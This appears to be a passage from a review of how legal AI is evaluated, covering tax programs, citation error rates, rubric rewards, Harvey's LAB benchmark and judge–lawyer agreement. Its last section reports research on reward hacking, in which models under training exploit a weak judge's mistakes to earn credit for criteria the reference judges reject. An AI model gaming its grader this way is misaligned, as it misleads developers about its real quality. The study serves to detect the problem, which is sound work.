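Hand translation helped a great deal but is expensive. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn official tax forms and their instructions into programs, with a separate function for each cell. They ran the programs on sample returns, compared every cell with its expected value, and had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong result. They then tested the finished programs on returns that accountants had written independently.

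GPT-6 got 66% of returns for 2025 completely right when it worked directly with web search, and 100% when it wrote a program in this way. Judging by the percentages, the two tests used different numbers of returns, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Writing the program seems to have mattered more than how the models repaired it. GPT-6's program reached 95% on the first attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 did better with ordinary debugging (95%) than with the cell-by-cell method (85%).

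A perfect test score still doesn't prove that a program follows the law, because the test returns used only about 73% of the branches in the programs. Han and colleagues therefore compared 50 of the functions that Opus 5.5 wrote with reference versions. They proved that 43 were equivalent for all inputs and found inputs on which the other seven differed. The generated function was wrong in six of those cases, and the reference was wrong in the seventh because it used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers where the official instructions specify $200,000. If the model had made the same mistake, the proof of equivalence would have succeeded even though both functions were wrong.

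Tax forms are also unusually easy to translate, because the tax authority has already turned the statute into steps that ordinary people can follow, but those people still have to supply the right facts. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, added contradictions to tax cases, such as saying that a couple files both jointly and separately. The four most accurate models, working without a solver, ignored the contradiction and gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time. When asked in a separate call whether the facts were consistent, the same models spotted 75% to 83% of the contradictions. This extra check takes little compute, but it can't detect false facts from a client if they are consistent with each other.

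### Error rates of legal research tools

Lawyers mostly use research tools that write prose with citations and don't use a program to compute the answer. In the best-known measurement of these tools' errors, from 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial tools that retrieve documents before answering. Demir reports that these tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries, although their makers had marketed some of them as free of such errors. In a separate study, general-purpose models gave such answers to at least 58% of queries.

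Some later papers misdescribe this result. For example, *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports the 17% to 33% as fabricated citations, but the figure also includes answers that misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support them.

Outright fabrication is rarer, but newer models have not consistently reduced it. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of citations were false in early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% in the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o, and 6.57% in the late-2025 model GPT-5.1. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference, so these rates exclude real cases cited for the wrong point. Newer models also cite more cases per document, including more lesser-known ones, so reviewers have more to check.

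Recent tests of commercial tools are harder to compare with the Stanford result. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, put 200 American legal research questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four AI products scored within four points of each other and were more accurate than the lawyers. Accuracy made up half of the overall score, and the rest included how well authorities supported the answer, so the overall score isn't a rate of false citations. The test also didn't include the market leaders, as *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes.

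Vendors continue to offer their tools for larger tasks. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that LexisNexis promotes surveys of the law in all fifty US states that take minutes instead of weeks. A missing provision would be hard to notice in such a survey. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that independent evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that existing evaluations measure different tasks. A firm may therefore have to test its current tool on the firm's own questions to find out how often the tool is wrong.

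## Grading legal work against experts' lists of criteria

A lawyer who knows the documents can list what a good memo about them should contain, and a model judge can mark each item as met or not met. This kind of task-specific list is called a rubric. It can cover things that looking up citations can't establish, such as whether the memo found the clause that could wreck a deal and whether its advice was sensible. Developers can use the rubric to score outputs during training or to test the model before release.

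### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They gave "pitfall" criteria, which are about avoiding common faults, a weight of 0.9.

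Suppose a tenant asks how to end a commercial lease early, and the rubric has three criteria:

- states that the lease requires six months' notice (essential, 1.0)
- works out the last day for giving notice (important, 0.7)
- avoids advising the tenant to stop paying rent (pitfall, 0.9)

A memo with the right notice period and date but with advice to the tenant to stop paying scores 1.7/2.6, or about 0.65. A memo with the right notice period but no date and no such advice scores 1.9/2.6, or about 0.73.

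A blank page would score 0.35, because it contains no bad advice. This does no harm in GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt. A developer can instead give the fault a negative weight, so that the bad advice subtracts 0.9 points. GRPO computes the same advantages either way, because the two scores differ only in their starting point and scale.

The two methods are easy to confuse, though. A sample science rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* gives a weight of −1 to the criterion that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility. Taken literally, this deducts a point from an answer that avoids the mistake. The pitfall in a sample medical rubric describes the fault, so a weight of +0.9 would reward an answer for committing it.

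### Results in medicine, science and law

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, working from reference answers. They then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up points. Compared with training on marks from 1 to 10 that a judge gave without a rubric, training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that physicians wrote criteria for, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

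The larger gain is less certain because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and on HealthBench. The smaller gain, on the science test, is better evidence that the trained model improved because that test has an answer key.

A further experiment used 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts to compare sources of rubrics:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
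| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

An expert may therefore not need to write the criteria by hand, but a model writes better criteria when it has a good answer to work from. Including pitfalls in the criteria made no difference in a similar test, where the result was 37.2% with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric is poor at predicting which mistakes other models will make. Inconsistent phrasing could also have contributed.

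Scale AI, the company behind that paper, tried the method on law. In one case, a company that counts shops' stock argued that its work was electronic data processing and therefore exempt from West Virginia sales tax. The criteria covered whether the answer said that the court had ruled for the tax commissioner, applied the right section of the state code, and explained that the service's "true object" was counting stock.

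Scale AI trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 51 cases and tested it on 41. Its accuracy in predicting the winner rose from 71.79% to 79.49%, while the much larger GPT-4.1 scored 76.92% without training on the task. Scale AI presents this as evidence that a small model with a good rubric can outperform a large one.

The percentages don't fit 41 cases, but they match 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39. If two cases were left out of the scoring, training added three correct answers and the small model beat GPT-4.1 by one, which is too small a difference to support the conclusion. The test also scored answers about who won, whereas the rubric mostly covered the reasoning.

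### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, the legal AI company, has applied rubrics to much longer work in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced LAB on 6 May 2026. The benchmark has 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and about 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. The model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools such as file search. It receives an instruction of about 50 words, like one a partner might send to a junior lawyer, and a folder of documents, some of them irrelevant. It must then produce a finished document.

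In one task, a buyer plans to acquire a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million. The agent must find the change-of-control clauses in Crestview's contracts, which can let the other party end or alter a contract if the company is sold. The folder contains eight material contracts and other papers, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. The agent then writes a memo for the deal team and the board.

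Harvey planted nine legal issues in the documents and wrote 57 criteria about them. Each issue has four to nine criteria, covering the facts, how serious the problem is, how much money is at stake and what to do. Some criteria only require the agent to notice a simple point, such as that one licence stops being exclusive after a sale. Others require it to combine documents, for example by adding up the total financial exposure or reconciling contracts that define a change of control differently.

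A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion, and the all-pass rate is the share of tasks completed. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the price or be discovered only after the deal closes.

This is a good reason to require that the work cover every issue, but a weaker reason to require that it meet every criterion, because LAB's criteria also cover formatting and severity ratings. A partner can correct a severity rating in a minute, whereas a contract missing from the memo may go unnoticed until the other side invokes it. The two failures count equally in the all-pass rate. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* also points out that Harvey sells legal AI, and that its team's choices define good legal work in the benchmark.

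### Meeting 96% of criteria but completing 27% of tasks

The two ways of scoring give very different impressions of the same work. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard dated 19 November 2026, reports both for 120 private tasks that Harvey holds back from the public:

| Model | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% |
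| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% |

Some of this gap is arithmetic. If each task had 60 criteria and the leader met each one independently with a probability of 96.3%, it would complete about 10% of tasks (0.963^60). It actually completed 27%, so its failures must cluster in some tasks, as one would expect if tasks differ in difficulty and rubric length.

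With 60 criteria per task, the leader misses about 2.2 on average, or about three on each of the 73% of tasks where it misses any. Most of its failed documents are therefore nearly complete by the rubric's standard. Neither score shows whether the missed criteria are trivial or central to what the client asked for.

Small differences in the criterion pass rate become large ones in the all-pass rate. Gemini 4 Argon is less than two points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the criterion pass rate but almost eleven points ahead in the all-pass rate. With only 120 tasks, the all-pass rate has a standard error of about four points, so the order of the top few models is unreliable.

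The all-pass rate is also sensitive to mistakes in the rubrics. Before this version of the leaderboard, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet. If the private tasks also average 60 criteria, those 17 were about 0.2% of the total, too few to affect the criterion pass rate much. But if each had been in a different task, 14% of the tasks would have been impossible to complete. Vals AI also fixed a bug that had kept the judges from seeing tracked changes in edited contracts.

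Judges' mistakes compound in the same way. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, at random, a perfect answer to a task with 60 criteria would pass only 55% of the time. Real mistakes probably concentrate on a few ambiguous criteria, which would affect fewer tasks, and wrongly accepting a criterion can raise the pass rate. Vals AI uses two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and averages their all-pass rates, so a task that only one of them passes counts as half. Averaging reduces the influence of either judge's biases but doesn't remove mistakes that they share.

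Some of the strongest general models do badly on this leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5.0% of tasks, while Muse Ember completed 25.0% at 12 cents per task. The cheaper model seems unlikely to be five times better at law. Results from a separate version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, partly explain the gap. Claude Fable 5.2 met 91.0% of criteria there, which would mean missing about five in a rubric of 60. Such work may be useful to a lawyer who will revise it anyway, but it will rarely pass a test that requires meeting every criterion.

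Artificial Analysis also checks each document for false statements and gives no credit for a task if any are material, even when the work meets every criterion. This changes the ranking. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of criteria, but its documents contained an average of 1.68 material false statements, and it scored 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest setting, met fewer criteria (93.8%) but averaged 0.06 such statements and scored 15.0%. A rubric that mostly lists required points won't catch an invented fact elsewhere in the document, so the all-pass rate alone can't establish that a document is safe to send.

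### Training Tenet on rubrics

Harvey used tasks like those in LAB to train its own model, Tenet. Harvey started from Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and worked with the training company Fireworks AI. The training set had about 1,750 tasks, averaging 50 criteria each. Harvey hired lawyers to invent the disputes and case files, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*.

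Harvey describes a reward that combines the share of criteria met, the number of legal issues solved, and a bonus for meeting every criterion. Another Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, acted as the judge. The training method compared several attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. When their scores were nearly tied, the judge graded them again to reduce noise. A small extra term favoured shorter documents.

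Rewarding only complete success would have wasted much of the training. Harvey sampled eight attempts per task, and the base model's all-pass rate on LAB was 10.8%. If every attempt had that chance of meeting all the criteria, all eight would fail on about 40% of tasks, and the model would learn nothing from those tasks. The real share would be higher because some tasks are much harder than others.

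In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a model that rewrites search queries. With a pass-or-fail reward, scores differed within only 6.5% of the groups. A reward that combined an expert rubric with a graded measure of the search results raised this to 44%.

Harvey reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many of LAB's held-out tasks as Kimi K3. Fireworks AI gives the figures as 19.7% and 10.8%, or about 24 and 13 of the 120 tasks. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because Kimi K3's came from an earlier Vals AI leaderboard, while Harvey ran Tenet on its own and gave it an extra tool for declaring its work finished. On a related set of 50 contract tasks, Tenet scored 11.3% and Kimi K3 9.3%, a difference of one task.

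LAB's tasks have the same structure as the training tasks, so tests that played no part in the training are more informative. On the corporate law part of APEX Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, Tenet scored 74.0% against a published 58.8% for Kimi K3. But Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness, the software that gives a model its files and tools and manages its work. Kimi K3 scored 67.5% in the same harness without any of Harvey's training, which leaves 6.5 points attributable to the training.

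Tenet also improved by about the same amount on Redline Bench, which tests contract negotiation, from 49.3% to 55.5%. This comparison is cleaner because Harvey used the benchmark's standard harness. On the hardest questions in a test of professional reasoning, the score rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Harvey's training seems to have made the model better at carrying out long legal tasks, but there is little sign that it reasons better about hard legal questions.

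An earlier project gives more detail on what this kind of training changes. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on LAB with GLM-5.1, another open-weight model. On 180 held-out tasks, the criterion pass rate rose from 85.3% to 91.3% and the all-pass rate from 5.9% to 12.6%. Applied Compute traced many of the newly met criteria to three changes:

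- 243 to more exact figures, for example no longer rounding 1.9 to 2
- 185 to producing the required document every time
- 70 to inventing fewer facts

Applied Compute concludes that the improvements "reflect real legal competence". The greater precision and the drop in invented facts support this, but many of the other gains came from using software correctly. In one antitrust task, the untrained model met 6.1% of the criteria after its script for creating the memo failed, while the trained model met 80.3%.

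GPT-5 Mini seems to have graded outputs in both training and testing. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes it as strong enough for both purposes because it matched the shared verdicts of two larger models on more than 97% of criteria. Even so, a test graded by the same model used to grade training is not an independent check.

### How much depends on the software around the model

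A different harness can raise scores as much as training can. In a Stanford student project, a new harness increased a 9-billion-parameter model's criterion pass rate on LAB from 40.29% to 69.14% without changing the model. The harness identified the type of task, linked each statement to a source document, and made the model check and repair its draft. The model still completed none of the 188 test tasks. When the students gave the same harness to GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, its criterion pass rate fell from 85.48% to 75.63%, perhaps because the fixed procedure hindered it.

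Harvey's first LAB results give some support for making a model check its draft. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) report in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* that agents that revised their work after checking it had an all-pass rate 1.5 percentage points higher on average. This difference is sizeable, given that the best model completed only 7.1% of tasks. But it is only a correlation, and the agents that revised their work may have been better models to begin with.

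Kimi K3's all-pass rate varies widely between leaderboards. It scored 10.8% on the Vals AI leaderboard that Harvey used for comparison and 14.9% on Mercor's *Harvey LAB*. Kimi, the model's own website, cites 26.7% from the first version of Artificial Analysis's test. That version looks stricter in some ways, because it left out Harvey's tools for creating documents and required exact file names, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). But it used a single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and let the model continue after its working memory filled up. It isn't possible to tell from the published scores which of these differences mattered most. A law firm therefore can't rely on all-pass rates from different leaderboards to choose between two products, even when the leaderboards use the same benchmark.

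## How well rubrics and model judges match lawyers' judgment

Before relying on a model judge, a developer can have lawyers mark a sample of the same answers and compare the results. The developer can compare single verdicts (such as whether a memo meets one criterion), total scores, or the ranking of several answers. A judge can match the lawyers on one of these but not another. For example, a judge that scores every memo too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, which is enough for GRPO, but its totals would mislead anyone deciding whether to release the model.

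### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which the judge and a lawyer agree, but a useless judge can score well on it. Suppose that a lawyer and a model judge each pass 90 of 100 answers, but fail different ones:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer passes | 80 | 10 |
| Lawyer fails | 10 | 0 |

They agree on 80% of the answers, yet the judge has passed all ten bad answers and rejected ten good ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

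kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both markers would pass an answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. If each marker had passed only 50 of the 100 answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a respectable kappa of 0.6.

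Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) got a result very close to the last one in *LexRubric*, a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions with 12,337 criteria written by experts. Three legal experts and a model judge, Qwen3.6-27B, marked six models' answers to 50 of the questions. The judge agreed with an expert on 79.36% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.589. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, so the result can't be explained by criteria that almost every answer passes.

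A LexRubric question has 19 criteria on average, so the judge and an expert would still differ on about four per answer. Many of these differences cancel out over a whole benchmark, and the judge ordered 90% of model pairs the same way the experts did. These differences are less likely to cancel out when GRPO compares a few attempts at one question.

Three other model judges put about 99% of model pairs in the same order as Qwen3.6-27B did. This is weak evidence that the order is right, because models can make the same mistakes. The 99% also isn't directly comparable with the experts' 90%, since the model judges ranked 18 models, including four very weak ones that are easy to place.

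Questions about contracts often have the problem in the table above, because most of the answers are right. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), at the legal AI company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, built a judge for such questions in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*. It splits an answer into separate points, labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and identifies any important points that are missing. In one example, an answer about payment terms made two correct points and one irrelevant one, but left out that late payment could lead to suspension of the service. The answer got full marks for correctness but two-thirds for relevance, because irrelevant and missing points both lower the relevance score.

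On Robin AI's own data, LeMAJ's correctness scores matched the lawyers' on 95% of answers after rounding, but the correlation was only 0.259. More than 90% of the answers are typically fully correct, so a judge that gave every answer full marks would have matched the lawyers almost as often. On a public dataset to which the team had added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers, LeMAJ matched the lawyers less often (88%), but the correlation was 0.700, which is much better evidence that it can find mistakes.

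Splitting answers into points also helped the lawyers agree on correctness. Two experts gave matching marks on 77% of the public dataset's answers when they used a five-point scale, and on 88% when they marked each point separately. Their agreement on relevance hardly changed, from 53% to 54%. These are raw percentages, so chance accounts for some of the agreement. Still, lawyers seem to largely agree on whether a statement about a contract is true, but much less on whether the client needed it or what else the answer should have included.

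### Choosing the better answer instead of scoring it

A lawyer may find it easier to say which of two memos is better than to score either one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, an older Harvey benchmark. The tasks include revising an indemnification clause and drafting questions for a client interview.

To see which method works better, the team needed outputs whose order of quality it already knew. It told Claude Opus 4.6 to write outputs that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions of each task at each level.

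Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then judged the outputs. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and 40 came through the data company Snorkel AI. For each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or chose the better one in each pair. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences.

| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
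|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual comparisons that matched the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when the three levels are ranked in the intended order and −1 when they are ranked in reverse. Yang and colleagues calculated it for each task after pooling all the lawyers' judgments, so it can be high even if individual lawyers only modestly favor the intended output. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each independently picks the intended output two-thirds of the time, a majority will pick it about 92% of the time.

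A single choice still goes against the intended order one time in three. The correlation of 0.908 is therefore relevant to a benchmark that can collect 17 judgments per comparison. In training, each answer usually gets one score, so comparing 66.9% with 54.2% better shows how the methods differ.

The rubrics did badly because they rarely separated the outputs. When the team compared outputs from different levels on a single criterion, the outputs got the same points about three-quarters of the time. Even between "excellent" and "intermediate", the better output got more points in 14.1% of these comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Adding more lawyers would not fix this, because they would all use the same criteria.

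These rubrics had 2 to 26 criteria, while tasks in Harvey's newer Legal Agent Benchmark average 60 criteria, so longer rubrics might do better. It is also possible that Claude covered the required points at every level and the lawyers who compared outputs were responding to something else.

Eight model judges showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order in 89.0% of its pairwise choices but 46.5% of its rubric comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures were 82.0% and 53.3%. Deductions were part of the problem with GPT-5.4's rubric scores. It gave "excellent" outputs more positive points than "intermediate" ones (10.3 against 9.4), but it also deducted more for faults such as errors and irrelevant material (3.0 against 1.9), so the "excellent" outputs scored slightly lower overall.

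Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the intended order better than the lawyers did, but this doesn't show that it is a better judge of legal work, because it could have been detecting features that Claude Opus 4.6 adds when told to write excellent work. Agreement with the lawyers is a more useful test of a model judge. The mean rank correlation between GPT-5.4's ordering and the lawyers' was only 0.375 for pairwise choices and 0.200 for rubrics.

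### How much of the preference was for longer answers

Length is an obvious possible confound. The "excellent" outputs were typically twice as long as the "intermediate" ones, and always picking the longer output would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time.

Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers to rejudge pairs, with the worse output replaced by a new version that was longer than the "excellent" one. The lawyers chose the "excellent" output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

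To estimate how much of the preference came from length, the team assumed that being longer had helped the "excellent" output exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. With L for the effect of length and Q for everything else:

70.3% = 50% + Q + L

43.7% = 50% + Q − L

This gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage. With length balanced, the lawyers would choose the "excellent" output 57.0% of the time, which isn't far above the 54.2% that rubrics achieved in the main study. However, the two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and length could have affected the rubric scores too. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for Q of 0.7 to 13.2 points.

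The lawyers may have been right to prefer longer work. A longer memo may contain more useful analysis, and the new version of the worse output may have been better in other ways. The most experienced lawyers, those with at least 20 years in practice, followed the intended order least often, in 55.7% of their pairwise choices, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this difference may be due to chance. It could also mean that lawyers who have read many memos did not find the "excellent" outputs much better.

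The study's design has other limits. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo can be thorough but muddled. All the rubrics came from Harvey, so other rubrics might have done better. The study is good evidence that pairwise comparison is faster and detects differences that these rubrics miss, but weaker evidence that a client should care about those differences.

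### The case for rubrics

A lawyer can prefer one of two memos even if both miss the clause that could wreck a deal, so a preference doesn't show whether either memo is good enough. A rubric shows which point is missing, so the developer can trace the fault and a sceptical reader can check the mark.

A model judge can also reuse an expert's rubric on any number of later answers, whereas a preference covers only the two answers that the lawyer compared. Ranking eight attempts at a task by comparing every pair takes 28 judgments, while scoring them individually takes eight.

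A detailed rubric also seems to work much better than asking a judge for one overall mark. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on financial models, the spreadsheets analysts build to value a company or plan a takeover, which took experts 18 hours on average to build. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.204 when it had only a general scale from 0 to 100, and at 0.627 with a detailed rubric. Some of the gain may have come from better knowledge of finance, because a finance professional designed the rubrics and someone without financial expertise wrote the general scale.

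Even with the rubric, the judge scored AI-built spreadsheets higher than the experts did, and Krumdick and colleagues found signs that it favoured its own outputs. People using the same rubrics were far more consistent, and their scores correlated with the lead expert's at 0.965. But a finance analyst guided these graders and checked their scorecards, which probably brought the scores closer together.

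Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters report a similar gain in law. Their judge divides a reference answer into required content and helpful but optional content. It checks how much of the required content an answer covers and how many of the answer's claims the reference supports. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with those of four legal experts, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave a single overall mark. The judge generates its criteria from the reference answer, and experts found that about 12% needed revision.

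These results are compatible with JudgmentBench. A rubric can be much better than an overall mark but worse than direct comparison at ordering similar answers. A developer could use rubrics for training and finding faults, and have lawyers compare a sample of outputs blind to check whether they prefer those with higher rubric scores. Given the length result, the outputs in each pair should be about the same length.

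### Thomson Reuters' tests of its own products

Thomson Reuters ran a large blind comparison of its Thomson model with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chen and colleagues had 35 attorney editors write 3,035 queries of the kind they would put to a language model at work, 2,009 of them legal. For each query, an editor saw unlabeled answers from Thomson and one rival, in random order. On legal queries, the editors preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival in 26% to 33%.

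The editors also rated each answer separately, and these ratings suggest that legal correctness was not the main reason for their preference. On a scale from 0 to 100, Thomson's scores for legal soundness ranged from 1.2 points below a rival's to 2.4 points above. It led by 5.1 to 9.5 points on completeness and by 5.7 to 9.1 on usefulness. Answer length could explain part of the lead on completeness, as it explained much of the preference in JudgmentBench.

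The systems also had unequal tools, since Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news while its rivals had web search, so the study compares whole products rather than models. The databases may not explain the result, though, because on legal queries the editors split almost evenly, 41% to 40%, between the full Thomson system and a "model only" version. They did prefer the full system to a version with only news search, by 57% to 24%.

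*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a smaller review in which experienced attorneys compared CoCounsel Legal's answers to 50 tasks with expert-written references. The tasks would take a lawyer an estimated six hours each on average, and CoCounsel finished each one in under eight minutes. The attorneys judged its answer stronger than the reference on nearly 40% of the tasks, so the reference was at least as good on the rest.

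The reviewers assessed correctness, completeness, readability and overall fitness for use, but Alexander gives no separate results for these. A law firm would want to know how often an answer contained a serious legal error, and a comparison with the reference doesn't measure this. Thomson Reuters, which sells these products, designed and ran both tests. Hiding the names from reviewers reduces bias in their marks, but the company still chose the tasks, the tools and the results to publish.

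If the attorneys were right about the 40%, the review also shows that a grader that rewards similarity to a reference answer could mark an answer down for being better than the reference.

### What "correct" means when lawyers disagree

All these measurements use experts' marks as the standard, but the experts often disagree. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), three legal experts rated each of 120 invented extracts from AI systems' technical documents, scoring from 1 to 5 how likely the system was to comply with one article of the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for several markers and graded scores.

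Some of this disagreement was about how to use the scale. One expert tended to give low marks and another high ones, and without these two, alpha rises to 0.786. But in one case, about risk management for a credit-scoring system, one expert gave a score of 1, meaning that the system very probably broke the law, and the other two gave a 5, meaning that it very probably complied.

Marino and colleagues used the median as the reference, which here is 5. If the dissenting expert had spotted a real breach, a model that found the same breach would lose marks for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the medians closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.863. This doesn't show that the model is more reliable than an expert, because a median smooths out individual quirks and so is easier to match than one person's marks.

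The cause of a disagreement should determine whether to average the scores, argue it out or report it. Averaging works well when some markers are harsher than others or make occasional slips, but badly when the dispute is real. For example, the mean of 1, 5 and 5 is about 3.7, which suggests mild confidence that the system complies, though none of the three experts held that view.

Discussing the disagreement is better when one expert may have seen something the others missed, since that expert can point to the relevant sentence. Chen and colleagues did something like this for LexRubric, where several experts independently drafted criteria for each question before the team reviewed and merged them. But the most senior or most stubborn person may win, and the final answer may then look more certain than it is. Keeping the original marks alongside the agreed one would at least record the dispute.

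Some disagreements will remain after the discussion because the law is unsettled. The correct answer should then describe the dispute, give the main arguments on each side and identify which is stronger. A rubric can include criteria for this, and LexRubric's experts agreed on common standards for answering under uncertainty. The rubric should also require a recommendation and penalise invented disputes. Otherwise a model could score well by calling every question contested, which wouldn't help a client decide whether to sue.

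If two lawyers agree on only 80% of criteria, a model judge that agrees with each of them 80% of the time may be doing as well as a third lawyer. A developer should therefore measure how often lawyers agree when grading the same answers before deciding that the judge needs improving.

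## How training exploits a grader, and how this is detected

Developers usually test a model judge on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers the judge marks. Suppose a judge wrongly credits one answer in twenty because it mistakes a confident summary for a complete analysis. On a fixed test, this lowers its accuracy by only five percentage points. In training, rewarding these answers makes confident summaries more common. After enough rounds, most answers may contain one, and the judge then makes far more mistakes even though it hasn't changed.

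A judge's score on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how it will perform in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as the standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers immediately agreed with the standard more closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.878) than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring (0.859). Yet models trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge ended with near-perfect scores from it and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b, while models trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge scored well with both.

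The team trained a second 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, this time without having it copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Its agreement was 0.851, almost the same as the first judge's, but models trained against it did badly by the standard.

### The exploitation rate

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far training exploits a judge's mistakes on medical and science questions. In each field, they used GRPO and rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model twice, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). Three reference judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

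Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three reference judges reject four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. A criterion that even one reference judge accepts does not count as exploited, so the measure is conservative.

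| Training judge | Field | Agreement with reference judges before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% |

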